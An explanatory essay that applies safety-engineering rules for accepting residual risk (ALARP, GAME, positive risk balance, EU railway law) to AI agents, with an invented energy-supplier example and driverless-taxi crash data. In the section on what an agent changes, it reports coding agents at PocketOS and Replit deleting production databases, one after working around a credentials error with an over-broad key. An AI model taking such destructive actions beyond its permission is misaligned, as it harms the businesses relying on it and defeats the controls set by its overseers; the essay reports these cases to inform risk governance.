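# Risk acceptance principles from safety engineering applied to AI agents

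## What it means to accept a risk from an AI agent

Safety engineers work out how a technical system can hurt people and keep that danger within limits. Their discipline developed around railways, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, none of which has been made free of danger. Before a new signalling system or reactor goes into service, someone therefore has to decide that the remaining danger is low enough. Regulators and engineers have written rules for that decision over several decades. Companies that deploy AI agents now face the same decision, but there are few settled rules for AI agents.

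An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools, with effects outside the conversation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a loop. The model plans the next step, and the software around it turns that plan into an action, such as a database query or a payment, and feeds the result back to the model as new input. A chatbot that looks up an account, finds a double payment and refunds it is an agent in this sense, but one that only answers questions about tariffs is not.

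### Risk, residual risk and acceptance

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends partly on how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid or limit the harm once something has gone wrong.

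If an agent can cancel visits by heating engineers, the hazard is that ability combined with the possibility that it misreads a request. The harm is a person falling ill in an unheated home. Whether this happens depends on the weather, whether the customer notices the cancellation, and how quickly the company can send someone else. A mistaken refund fits the definition of harm only if money counts as property, and it can reasonably be treated that way in a decision about deployment.

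Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. ISO/IEC rank those measures. Safe design comes first, because built-in protection is likely to keep working. Guards and protective devices come second, because they can fail or people can get around them. Information for users comes last, because users may not follow it. For the agent above, the safest design leaves out the cancellation tool. A guard would be a separate program that blocks cancellations for vulnerable customers, and information would be a notice asking customers to check their bookings.

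An acceptance criterion is the stated rule for judging whether the residual risk is low enough to go ahead. ISO/IEC treat "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as synonyms, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, separates them in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). In HSE's usage, tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people will take more or less as it stands. A company can deploy an agent whose errors it merely tolerates, but on HSE's usage it then has to keep monitoring those errors and reduce them when it can.

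A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In this practice, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. ISO/IEC, by contrast, tie tolerable risk to the current values of society, and a company may see its risks differently than society does. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about autonomous robots that keep learning after release. They ask for the residual risk to be limited and justified, and for the assessment to stay open to revision, because even a robot whose behaviour fits human values very closely might learn to do something people find unacceptable.

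*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers of the most capable AI models usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards once a model reaches them. These thresholds concern what a model could do. The criteria of safety engineering start from an estimate of how often someone will get hurt in a particular use and how badly, which capability thresholds don't provide.

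### Three routes in European railway law

European railway law is unusually clear about when a risk counts as acceptable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) applies when somebody makes a significant change to a railway's equipment, operation or organisation. The "proposer" of the change, often a train operator or the company that runs the track, defines the system and its boundaries and lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard. Experts may set aside hazards whose risk is very small, provided that their combined risk does not exceed a defined share of the total. For the remaining hazards, the proposer must show that the risk is acceptable by one or more of three routes. An independent assessor checks the work but may not dictate which route the proposer uses.

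The shortest route is to follow a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard when engineers apply it correctly. The code must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway industry, or the proposer must justify it to the assessor. If the code covers the hazard, the risk is legally acceptable and needs no further analysis. A proposer who departs from the code must show at least the same level of safety by other means.

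A proposer can also compare the new system with a reference system, one that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still be approved today. The two must have similar functions and interfaces and work under similar operational and environmental conditions. The proposer can then take safety requirements from the reference system's analyses or its accident record. Wherever the new system deviates from the reference system, the proposer must show that the new one is at least as safe.

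Hazards that neither route covers require explicit risk estimation. The proposer estimates how often the harm would occur and how serious it would be, in numbers, words or both, and compares the result with criteria drawn from European or national law. Railway engineers often use this method for complex or novel changes. The results must be accurate enough to support a decision, and a minor change in the assumptions must not significantly change the safety requirements.

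Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU. In *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), its rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, advises that a proposer who applies these principles correctly to all identified hazards, and puts suitable controls in place, should have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. None of the principles covers a hazard that nobody has identified.

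Phil Koopman, a specialist in embedded systems at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends that engineers try the established principles for acceptable risk before they make up their own. Five criteria have the best claim to apply to agents, and each stands in some relation to the railway routes:

- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the British rule that a risk must come down until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the gain, and it draws on both codes of practice and explicit estimation.
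- GAME, from the French for "overall at least equivalent", stretches the reference-system route from single hazards to the system as a whole.
- A numerical target supplies the yardstick for explicit estimation, and the railway regulation itself contains such targets for technical functions whose failure could kill.
- Graded rigour, under which the worst effect of a failure determines how strictly engineers must develop and check a system, is closest to a code of practice, although the regulation also demands it alongside the numerical targets.
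- Benefit-risk analysis, familiar from medical devices, asks whether the gain to users outweighs the residual risk, and none of the three railway routes includes that step.

### What an agent changes

All three routes begin by defining the system's purpose, boundary, interfaces and surrounding conditions. For conventional software, an engineer can usually write that definition down. A booking form, for example, accepts an account number and a date, and a tester can work through the kinds of entry it allows. But an agent accepts whatever a customer types, and two sentences with the same meaning can produce different results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for their test tasks without changing the meaning, and found that sensitivity to the wording differed substantially between models.

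The same request to an agent can also turn out differently on different days. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two collections of tests. Where the supplier allowed it, they switched off the random sampling that language models normally use to pick words. Outcomes still varied. They attribute this to causes such as busy servers adding numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes out of five give 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it in both collections.

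One of the collections simulates airline customer service, with refunds, changed bookings and cancellations. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The most recent models broke the rules far less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. But this part of the study used only 26 tasks, which is enough to compare models but far too few to establish an error rate of around one in 10,000.

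Errors matter more when the software can act. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, along with the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's AI incident register entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). According to the founder's account, reported by Techzine, the agent was working on a task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem itself, using an access key that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. The hosting provider later confirmed to Live Science, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, that it had restored the data. A conventional script would most likely have stopped at the credentials error.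 The key's broad permissions were an ordinary security mistake, which led to an outage because the agent tried to get around the error.

A written prohibition in an agent's instructions is closer to a warning notice than to a guard, because the agent may still be able to take the prohibited action. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code freeze", a period in which nobody is supposed to change the running system. Fortune (2025), citing posts by the entrepreneur who was testing the agent, reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives.

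The company that deploys an agent often rents the model from a supplier, who can update or withdraw it. Under the railway regulation, the proposer must also manage the risks that suppliers bring in. Another assessor has to honour an earlier approval only if the system will work under the same conditions as before. The regulation's tests for a significant change include novelty, complexity and whether the operator can go back to the old system. Replacing the model could easily count as significant on all of these, particularly if the supplier has switched off the old version. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list what an AI system depends on, or to divide responsibility where one company's part meets another's.

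### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. An energy supplier uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent handles 1,000,000 conversations a year for 400,000 customers, of whom 4,000 depend on heating or power for medical reasons. It can issue refunds, change payment plans, and book or cancel engineer visits. With all protective measures in place, it takes a wrong consequential action in one conversation in 10,000, with an average loss of £300. One in 200 of those actions leaves a medically dependent customer without heat or power, and each such cut-off carries a 1% chance of death. The table compares the agent with the staff it replaces, assuming the same number of conversations and the same 1% chance of death per cut-off.

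| Invented figures | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions per 10,000 conversations | 1 | 1.5 |
| Wrong actions a year | 100 | 150 |
| Share that cut off a dependent customer | 1 in 200 | 1 in 500 |
| Cut-offs of dependent customers a year | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.005 | 0.003 |

The agent's errors cost £30,000 a year. They are also expected to cause 0.005 deaths a year, or one death in 200 years of operation, which is a yearly risk of 1.25 in a million for each of the 4,000 dependent customers. The agent makes a third fewer errors than the staff did, but a larger share of them are dangerous, and more deaths are expected overall. Whether the company's customer service is now safer depends on which of these quantities the acceptance criterion measures.

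The figures also hold only if customers use the agent within the bounds the company foresaw when testing it, and nobody writes to the agent to make it fail. The failures must be independent of each other, so that 100 wrong actions a year means 100 scattered mistakes and not the same mistake made with 100 customers in one afternoon. The company must also be able to find out the rate. If dependent customers lose heat or power once every two years on average, there is about a 61% chance that a given year will pass without a case, so the company would learn very little about the rate that matters most from a first year with no cases.

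## The case for reducing risk until further effort is grossly disproportionate

Under the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the energy supplier would begin by asking what more it could do to prevent harm, and it would have to justify each precaution it left out. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, treats that phrase as interchangeable with "so far as is reasonably practicable", the phrase in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Employers owe the Act's general duties to their staff and to members of the public whom their business may affect. Those duties could plausibly extend to a company whose software leaves a sick person without heating.

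### A test from the coal mines

The Court of Appeal set out the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The case concerned a duty in the Coal Mines Act 1911 to secure the roof and sides of every "travelling road", a passage that miners use underground. According to CASCAIDr's 2017 summary of the judgment, the duty was absolute, and a mine owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and would be excused only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

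ALARP puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, and it favours safety. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a precaution is worth taking only if its benefits exceed its cost. Under ALARP, a company may have to take it even when the cost is higher. HSE gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be worth the money.

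Most decisions involve no calculation. Inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice, and a company that departs from it must show that its own measures work at least as well. Where a technology is too new to have its own good practice, HSE expects the company to follow existing good practice as far as it can and then look for further measures that would reduce the risk. The company should adopt these unless a comparison of risk and sacrifice rules them out. Professional judgement is often enough for that comparison, for instance when a measure is plainly cheap and effective.

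### Three bands of risk

Weighing costs against risks does not limit how large a risk can be, so a company could defend a very dangerous activity by arguing that every further precaution would cost too much. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) addresses this by sorting risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and the activity must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A risk in the middle band is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable and someone reviews it periodically. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", comparable to risks people treat as trivial in daily life. Inspectors would not usually press for further reductions in this band, but the duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies.

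HSE puts the top of the tolerable band for workers at a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year. For members of the public exposed to a risk for the benefit of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. For both groups, risks below about 1 in a million a year are broadly acceptable. These figures are guidelines, and HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do far better. In construction, for example, the risk of death in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438. The upper limits come from HSE's work on nuclear power, and HSE warned in its 1992 nuclear document that exactly the same limits do not apply to every industry.

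The invented agent causes an expected 0.005 deaths a year among 400,000 customers, an average individual risk of about 1.25 in 100 million. That is 80 times lower than the broadly acceptable line, but the 4,000 dependent customers bear all of the risk, and theirs is 1.25 in a million, slightly above the line. A low average would not necessarily satisfy the regulator. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of dying in a gas incident in Great Britain was 1 in 1.51 million, but HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants at greater risk.

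HSE justifies the bands by arguing that simpler rules fail when used alone. A fixed limit on individual risk tends to make regulators plan for unrealistic worst cases, at disproportionate cost. Pure cost-benefit analysis allows any level of risk if the benefits are large enough. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology would force furniture makers to keep their factories as clean as medicine factories. The bands combine the three, with a limit at the top, a weighing of costs below it and good practice throughout. This combination is probably the best reason to apply ALARP to AI agents, because their uses range from booking appointments to controlling machinery, and the same rule can require very little of one agent and forbid another.

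### The test applied to the example agent

To make the comparison in numbers, a company converts both the sacrifice and the reduction in risk into money. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views circulated by Britain's pipeline operators, gives the test as a ratio. A measure is not worth doing if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor,

where the factor is somewhere above 1 and depends on the size of the risk, among other things. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to set it, and HSE has no formula for it either. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE submitted in 1987 to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station. The factor was up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

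Suppose the energy supplier could have a person check the agent's consequential actions before they take effect. The figures for this check are invented, like the others in the example. The check costs £60,000 a year and halves the agent's errors, which saves £15,000 of the £30,000 in yearly losses and prevents 0.0025 deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, the reduction in deaths is worth £5,000. The total benefit is £20,000 a year, a third of what the check costs.

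HSE used a figure of about £1 million in 2001 prices, and £2 million is a plausible equivalent now that prices and incomes have risen. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and HSE stresses that it is not a price on anyone's life. A value of £1 million means that the average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying.

The company must introduce a human check if the factor is 10, but not if it is 2. The low average risk supports a factor of 2, but the dependent customers' risk is 100 times the average, and the factor should rise with the risk. HSE's rules of thumb don't fix a factor between 2 and 10 for a risk of 1.25 in a million, so someone has to choose one, and that choice determines whether the company needs the check.

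The comparison also depends on whether the company counts a saving as a benefit or as a reduction in cost. HSE treats savings unrelated to health and safety as a reduction in the cost of a measure. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers hazardous installations, inspectors likewise compare the net sacrifice with the benefits of reducing the risk. If the £15,000 consists of mistaken refunds that the company would otherwise have paid, the company subtracts it from the £60,000 cost, and only the £5,000 for prevented deaths remains as a benefit.

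| Invented figures, per year | Losses counted as a benefit | Losses deducted from the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the human check | £60,000 | £45,000 |
| Benefit | £20,000 | £5,000 |
| Cost ÷ benefit | 3 | 9 |
| Required with a factor of 2? | No | No |
| Required with a factor of 10? | Yes | Yes |

HSE wants companies to vary their assumptions, particularly when they use the analysis to argue against a measure. At £1 million per death, the ratio of 9 becomes 18, and the company could refuse the check even with a factor of 10. If 5% of cut-offs were fatal instead of 1%, both ratios would fall below 2, and the check would be required whichever of these factors applied. The company averages one cut-off every two years, so it has almost no data for estimating that percentage.

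A company that stopped at the human check would also have misapplied the rule, which covers every other reasonably practicable measure. At the £2 million valuation, preventing all the expected deaths is worth £10,000 a year. With a factor of 2, the company would have to pay up to £20,000 a year for a guard that completely prevented the agent from cutting off dependent customers. A software block on cancelling bookings for 4,000 listed customers might well cost less and would remove at least part of the danger.

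### Reasonableness and the EU AI Act

European lawmakers had to choose between this approach and a stricter one when they wrote the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required risks from "high-risk" AI systems to be reduced "as far as possible" through design and development, and did not mention cost. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) call this requirement unworkable. Developers can always add one more safeguard, so the rule sets no point at which they can stop.

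Their main evidence comes from medical devices, where the Commission had insisted that manufacturers reduce risks without regard to economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices said they were unsure where to stop. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost analyses in a separate document. In practice, manufacturers stopped at the "state of the art", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino think often means current industry practice. They doubt that this serves the public, and point out that Google announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, for fear of losing ground to OpenAI.

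Fraser and Bello y Villarino would have regulators borrow the idea of reasonableness from negligence law. A court deciding whether someone took reasonable care considers how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what precautions would cost and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. Cost matters because customers end up paying for safety measures, and an AI system that improves medical triage does no good if nobody can afford it. They accept that people will disagree about how to weigh these factors, and that companies will be tempted to resolve every doubt in favour of lower costs. They see ALARP as a possible compromise because the gross disproportion test favours caution, and does so more strongly as the risk grows. That suits a technology with some very unlikely but very grave dangers. They also want regulators and affected groups to take part, since technical standards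 bodies have little experience of human rights.

The human check supports only part of their case. ALARP would require the energy supplier to write down its costs, its valuation of a death and its disproportion factor so that a regulator could challenge them, which is better than leaving them in a hidden spreadsheet. But the company could still write a respectable justification for either decision.

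The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains no gross disproportion test. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The European Parliament had wanted "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the final text omits "reasonably" there. The word does appear elsewhere in the article, which covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing about the draft Act, thought "as far as technically feasible" workable only alongside other references to reasonableness. How much weight cost will carry under the final text is therefore open to argument. The Act's original timetable applied these duties from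 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest.

### ALARP for AI models

Engineers suggested ALARP for language models before agents were common. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) examined Codex, an early OpenAI code-writing model that struggled with anything larger than a single function or module. They recommended ALARP as a basis for choosing safeguards, but left each system's designers to weigh the costs.

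More recently, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* turned to ALARP for the most capable models. If there is even a negligible chance that a model will cause an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite, and multiplying it by a probability no longer gives a useful number. The paper proposes that the risk owner might still deploy the model once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This works only if the risk owner judges the proportion rather than calculating it. In a calculation, an infinite harm makes every reduction in its probability infinitely valuable, so no cost could be disproportionate, and the company would have to keep adding safeguards or give up the model. HSE's bands lead to a different answer, because HSE holds that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, when their consequences are too extreme.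 Such a risk belongs in the top band, where a company cannot use the cost of precautions to justify running it.

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, give a full numerical example, for a much simpler kind of AI. They define a model's risk as the expected cost of using it:

R = Σₛ Pr(s) × Σₒ Pr(o | s) × C(d(o), s)

Here s is the true state, o is the model's output, d(o) is the decision based on that output, and C is the cost of that decision if s is true. The example uses X-ray images of welds. A neural network sorts each image into one of four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (small cavities in the metal) and lack of penetration (weld metal missing from the joint). It classified 231 of 246 test images correctly, but classified nine defective welds as having no anomaly.

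They compared three ways to inspect the images. In the first, an inspector examines every image for £350 and is assumed never to make a mistake. In the second, the network works alone. In the third, a hybrid, the inspector sees only images that the network labels as cracking or lack of penetration. The table gives the expected cost per image, including repairs and later failures.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Hybrid |
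|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, but the inspector is cheapest for all defective ones because a missed defect can lead to an expensive failure. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is the better choice overall only when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

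On cracked welds, the hybrid costs even more than the network alone, because the company also pays an inspector who never sees the cracks that the network passed as sound. A customer-service agent would have the same weakness if it asked a person to review only the actions it recognised as dangerous, so the energy supplier's human check would also have to cover actions that look harmless.

The method allows for errors that a small test may have missed, as the figures for lack of penetration show. The network recognised all 60 welds with this defect in the test, yet using it on one costs about £1,500 more than the £3,000 repair. Nearly all of the difference comes from a chance of about 1 in 64 that the network will pass such a weld as sound. Di Francesco and colleagues include that chance because 60 successes are too few to rule it out. By the same method, the energy supplier could not enter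 zero deaths just because none occurred in the first year.

They also calculated that further testing on 100 images of welds with lack of penetration is worth at most £5,107. They consider the risk ALARP when further testing would cost more than it is worth. This is an ordinary cost-benefit rule and is laxer than the one in *Edwards*. With HSE's factor of 2 for low public risks, the company might have to spend about £10,200.

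An agent would be much harder to analyse this way. The weld network has four possible outputs, each with a known consequence, but an agent can combine refunds, payment plans and engineer visits in many ways, depending on what customers type. The company could still apply the method to one narrow decision, such as whether to cancel a visit.

### Objections and replies

New safeguards for agents appear every month, and a company that must adopt every reasonably practicable one might never finish. HSE includes the idea that ALARP means continually raising standards in its list of "fallacies". Companies should review new controls from time to time, but need to adopt them only where the cost is not grossly disproportionate, and the owner of an old plant may not have to bring it up to modern standards. This reply fits agents less well than factories, because rebuilding a chemical plant is expensive,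 whereas a new filter or a tighter permission may take an afternoon to install. Many more upgrades would therefore be required, and the main expense would often be testing the agent again after each one. Still, a duty to install cheap and effective safeguards soon after they appear doesn't seem unreasonable. HSE also accepts weaker controls if sound evidence shows that a risk is smaller than people thought.

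ALARP relies heavily on good practice, and little good practice for agents is universally accepted. HSE reserves the term for standards that it has recognised as satisfying the law, after discussion with employers, unions, suppliers and others. A safeguard does not qualify just because a few careful companies use it. For new technology, HSE's fallback is to apply existing good practice as far as it goes. Ordinary rules of computer security, such as narrow permissions and separate backups, already apply to agents and would have prevented much of the damage in the PocketOS deletion. Beyond those rules, a company has to reason from first principles, and two competent companies could reach different results. HSE's advice may also change, since it is reviewing the ALARP guidelines for its inspectors, which date from 2001.

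A more serious worry is that the company itself estimates what the human check would cost and how many errors it would catch, and it saves money if it concludes that the check costs too much. Under HSE's rules, a company may count only the costs necessary to carry out the measure, so it cannot use the price of a luxury version where a standard one would do. Whether it can afford the measure is irrelevant. *Risk Acceptance* (2022), a procedure of Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD), likewise rules out budget limits as a justification, and requires a safety committee and a safety manager to agree that the evidence is sufficient. HSE also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for a decision.

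These safeguards work if somebody outside the project reads the analysis, as happens in defence projects and on major industrial sites. But a retailer or energy supplier that deploys a customer-service agent may not have to show its calculation to anyone until a customer has died. Without an outside reader, the burden of proof from *Edwards* helps the victim's family in court but has little influence on the decision to deploy.

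Companies can also misjudge whether a system's risk is ALARP by assessing hazards one at a time. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, in *Interpreting ALARP*, found that safety arguments commonly claim that a system's risk is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is. They give several reasons why this may not follow. A measure against one hazard can make another worse. For example, fire protection on a submarine can increase the risk of drowning. Several hazards can also need the attention of the same operator, who cannot deal with them all at once. And one measure can reduce several risks, so its cost looks excessive when compared with the reduction in any one of them.

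The human check is a case of this last kind. Its £60,000 cost is 4 times the £15,000 in money losses and 12 times the £5,000 for deaths. With a factor of 3.5, a company that assessed each hazard separately could reject the check both times, but the cost is only 3 times the combined £20,000, so the check is required. Menon and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing whole designs. In their informal version of the test, a design with risk R and cost C is ALARP if no safer alternative, with risk R′ and cost C′, is cheaper or offers a risk reduction per extra pound, (R − R′) ÷ (C′ − C), above an agreed rate. The alternatives can include leaving a tool out of the agent, which is easy to overlook when listing add-on safeguards.

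Many harms that agents cause have no agreed place on either scale. HSE's numerical bands cover only deaths, and its benchmark value is for preventing a death. Mistaken refunds can be measured in pounds, but people can disagree about whether they are a harm or a business cost, as the ratios of 3 and 9 show. If customers lose the money, for example through wrong charges, it makes no sense to deduct it from the company's costs. Khlaaf and colleagues included discrimination, psychological injury and the denial of important services among the harms of language models, and none of these has a standard price.

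An assessor can apply ALARP without putting a monetary value on harm. The judges in *Edwards* asked for a comparison of risk and sacrifice, and HSE accepts that common sense or professional judgement can often supply it. If an agent might read out a customer's address to a violent former partner, and an identity check costs a few pence per conversation, the check is clearly justified even without a monetary value for privacy. A human review that costs £60,000 a year and prevents a handful of less serious disclosures is much harder to judge. HSE's factors of 2 and 10 cannot help there, because the cost has to be divided by the value of the benefit, and there is no agreed value.

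## The case for requiring an agent to be at least as safe as what it replaces

Before the energy supplier had an agent, it had customer service staff, who also made mistakes. Under ALARP, the company has to estimate the cost of each further precaution and choose a disproportion factor. It could avoid both steps by comparing the agent with the staff and checking that customers are no worse off than before.

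France and Germany have both made this kind of comparison a principle for transport. France's principle, GAME ("globalement au moins équivalent"), requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. An older railway version, GAMAB, ends in "aussi bon" ("as good") and works in much the same way. Germany's principle is a positive risk balance, which means that automated driving causes less harm overall than human driving.

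### How GAME works

France's transport code applies GAME to automated road transport, such as driverless shuttles on set routes. Article R. 3152-2 requires the overall level of safety for users, operating staff and third parties to be at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of systems providing comparable services. STRMTG, the government's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, also deals with automated road vehicles. Its *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) explains how an operator can show that it meets this requirement. Operators may use a different method from the guide's, but an accredited independent body has to assess it.

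STRMTG expects operators to work through the hazards one by one, even though the word "overall" suggests a single sum. For each hazard, operators have much the same three ways to show that the risk is acceptable as in European railway law, but they must follow any regulation or recognised technical standard that covers the hazard.

GAME is stricter than railway law about what can serve as a reference system. The system must have run for at least two years with a good safety record, normally in France or elsewhere in the EU. It must also be of the same type, such as another driverless shuttle for a driverless shuttle, although STRMTG allows some flexibility for components that other kinds of transport share. The operator must justify every difference between the two systems, as on the railways, and must also allow for improvements in engineering practice since the reference system was designed.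 STRMTG sees little point in looking for a comparable route, since each has its own junctions, speeds and traffic, so it always requires a separate analysis of the route.

STRMTG lets operators make up for a weakness in one part of the system with an improvement in another, or with an operating measure such as stricter maintenance, if they can justify it. If one hazard remains too dangerous, the operator may weigh it against others, but must consider whether society would accept the kind of accident involved. The operator cannot count as a safety gain any accidents avoided because passengers take the shuttle instead of driving.

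When a new kind of vehicle has no acceptable reference system, the law allows a specific safety study instead. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) describes how to carry one out. The operator works back from each possible accident to its causes, and forward from each possible malfunction to its effects. For some hazards, the operator can borrow a standard from another field, such as using the existing rules for bus doors for a shuttle door that might trap a passenger. For collisions, the operator can derive a numerical target from the accident record of ordinary traffic.

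On France's local and departmental roads, that record shows 6.31 fatal accidents per billion kilometres, or one every 158 million kilometres. STRMTG multiplies this rate by 0.2, which makes the target one fatal accident every 792 million kilometres. It does this partly because the standard is a competent and careful driver and partly because the EU aims to reduce road deaths. "At least equivalent" therefore means five times as safe as the traffic of 2015 to 2019, before any further margin for the system's novelty. The operator must also subtract the share of accidents with other causes, such as mechanical faults or another car running into a shuttle at a red light, which leaves an even stricter target for the electronics and software.

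An operator that meets the target on average must still address particular danger spots. If the shuttle handles one junction badly, STRMTG expects the operator to fix the problem, perhaps by changing the junction's layout. If the vehicles cannot cope with heavy snow, they should not run in it.

### Positive risk balance

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on automated and connected driving, appointed by the federal transport minister, published a rule that authorities should license an automated driving system only if it promises at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving. The commission did not explain how a manufacturer could show this before selling any cars.

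Researchers at BMW proposed a framework in 2022, with a structure taken from the approval of medicines in Europe. They wanted one that left monetary costs out of the comparison. They measure safety performance (SP) as the average distance between collisions:

SP = m ÷ n

Here m is the distance driven in a year and n is the number of collisions in that year. The risk balance is positive if SP is higher for the automated car than for human drivers.

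The human figure is uncertain. On German motorways, the average distance between fatal collisions involving a passenger car varied from 591 million to 782 million kilometres, depending on the year. The researchers therefore average several years, set the target two standard deviations above the average, and recommend a further margin for uncertain data. They leave open whether the standard should be an average driver or an attentive one, since crash statistics do not separate the two. They also count collisions outside the conditions in which the system drives if the system would affect them, so a car that never exceeds 130 km/h gets credit for avoiding crashes at 180 km/h.

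A manufacturer cannot prove through road testing before launch that its driving system is at least as safe as the human driver it replaces. The BMW researchers imagine a company selling 5,000 cars a year, each of which drives 5,000 kilometres a year on motorways with the system switched on. At present crash rates, those cars would have about 280 collisions in five years, and only 33 of them would cause injuries.

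A method BMW researchers published in 2023 relies on simulation instead. They simulated a motorway system that brakes to a halt in its lane if the driver ignores a request to take over. The system reduced collisions by 57.3% when another vehicle cut in, but by only 11.5% when passing a motorway entrance. Collisions increased in a few situations, typically when the system reached its technical limits, such as when it braked to a halt and no driver took over. The researchers weighted the results by how often each kind of conflict leads to accidents in Germany. They found that crashes fell by 31.8% overall and concluded that the system could be expected to achieve a positive risk balance. A manufacturer using this method can accept a higher risk in rare situations if the total falls, whereas a French operator would have to justify each such increase.

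### Evidence from a driverless fleet

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough to be compared with human drivers using real crashes. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, publishes such a comparison for Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, where its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The human benchmark comes from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the figure for injury crashes because official estimates suggest that 32% of them are never reported to the police.

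| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. No type of crash got worse, but the gains were uneven. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 48% figure includes crashes in which human drivers ran into its cars.

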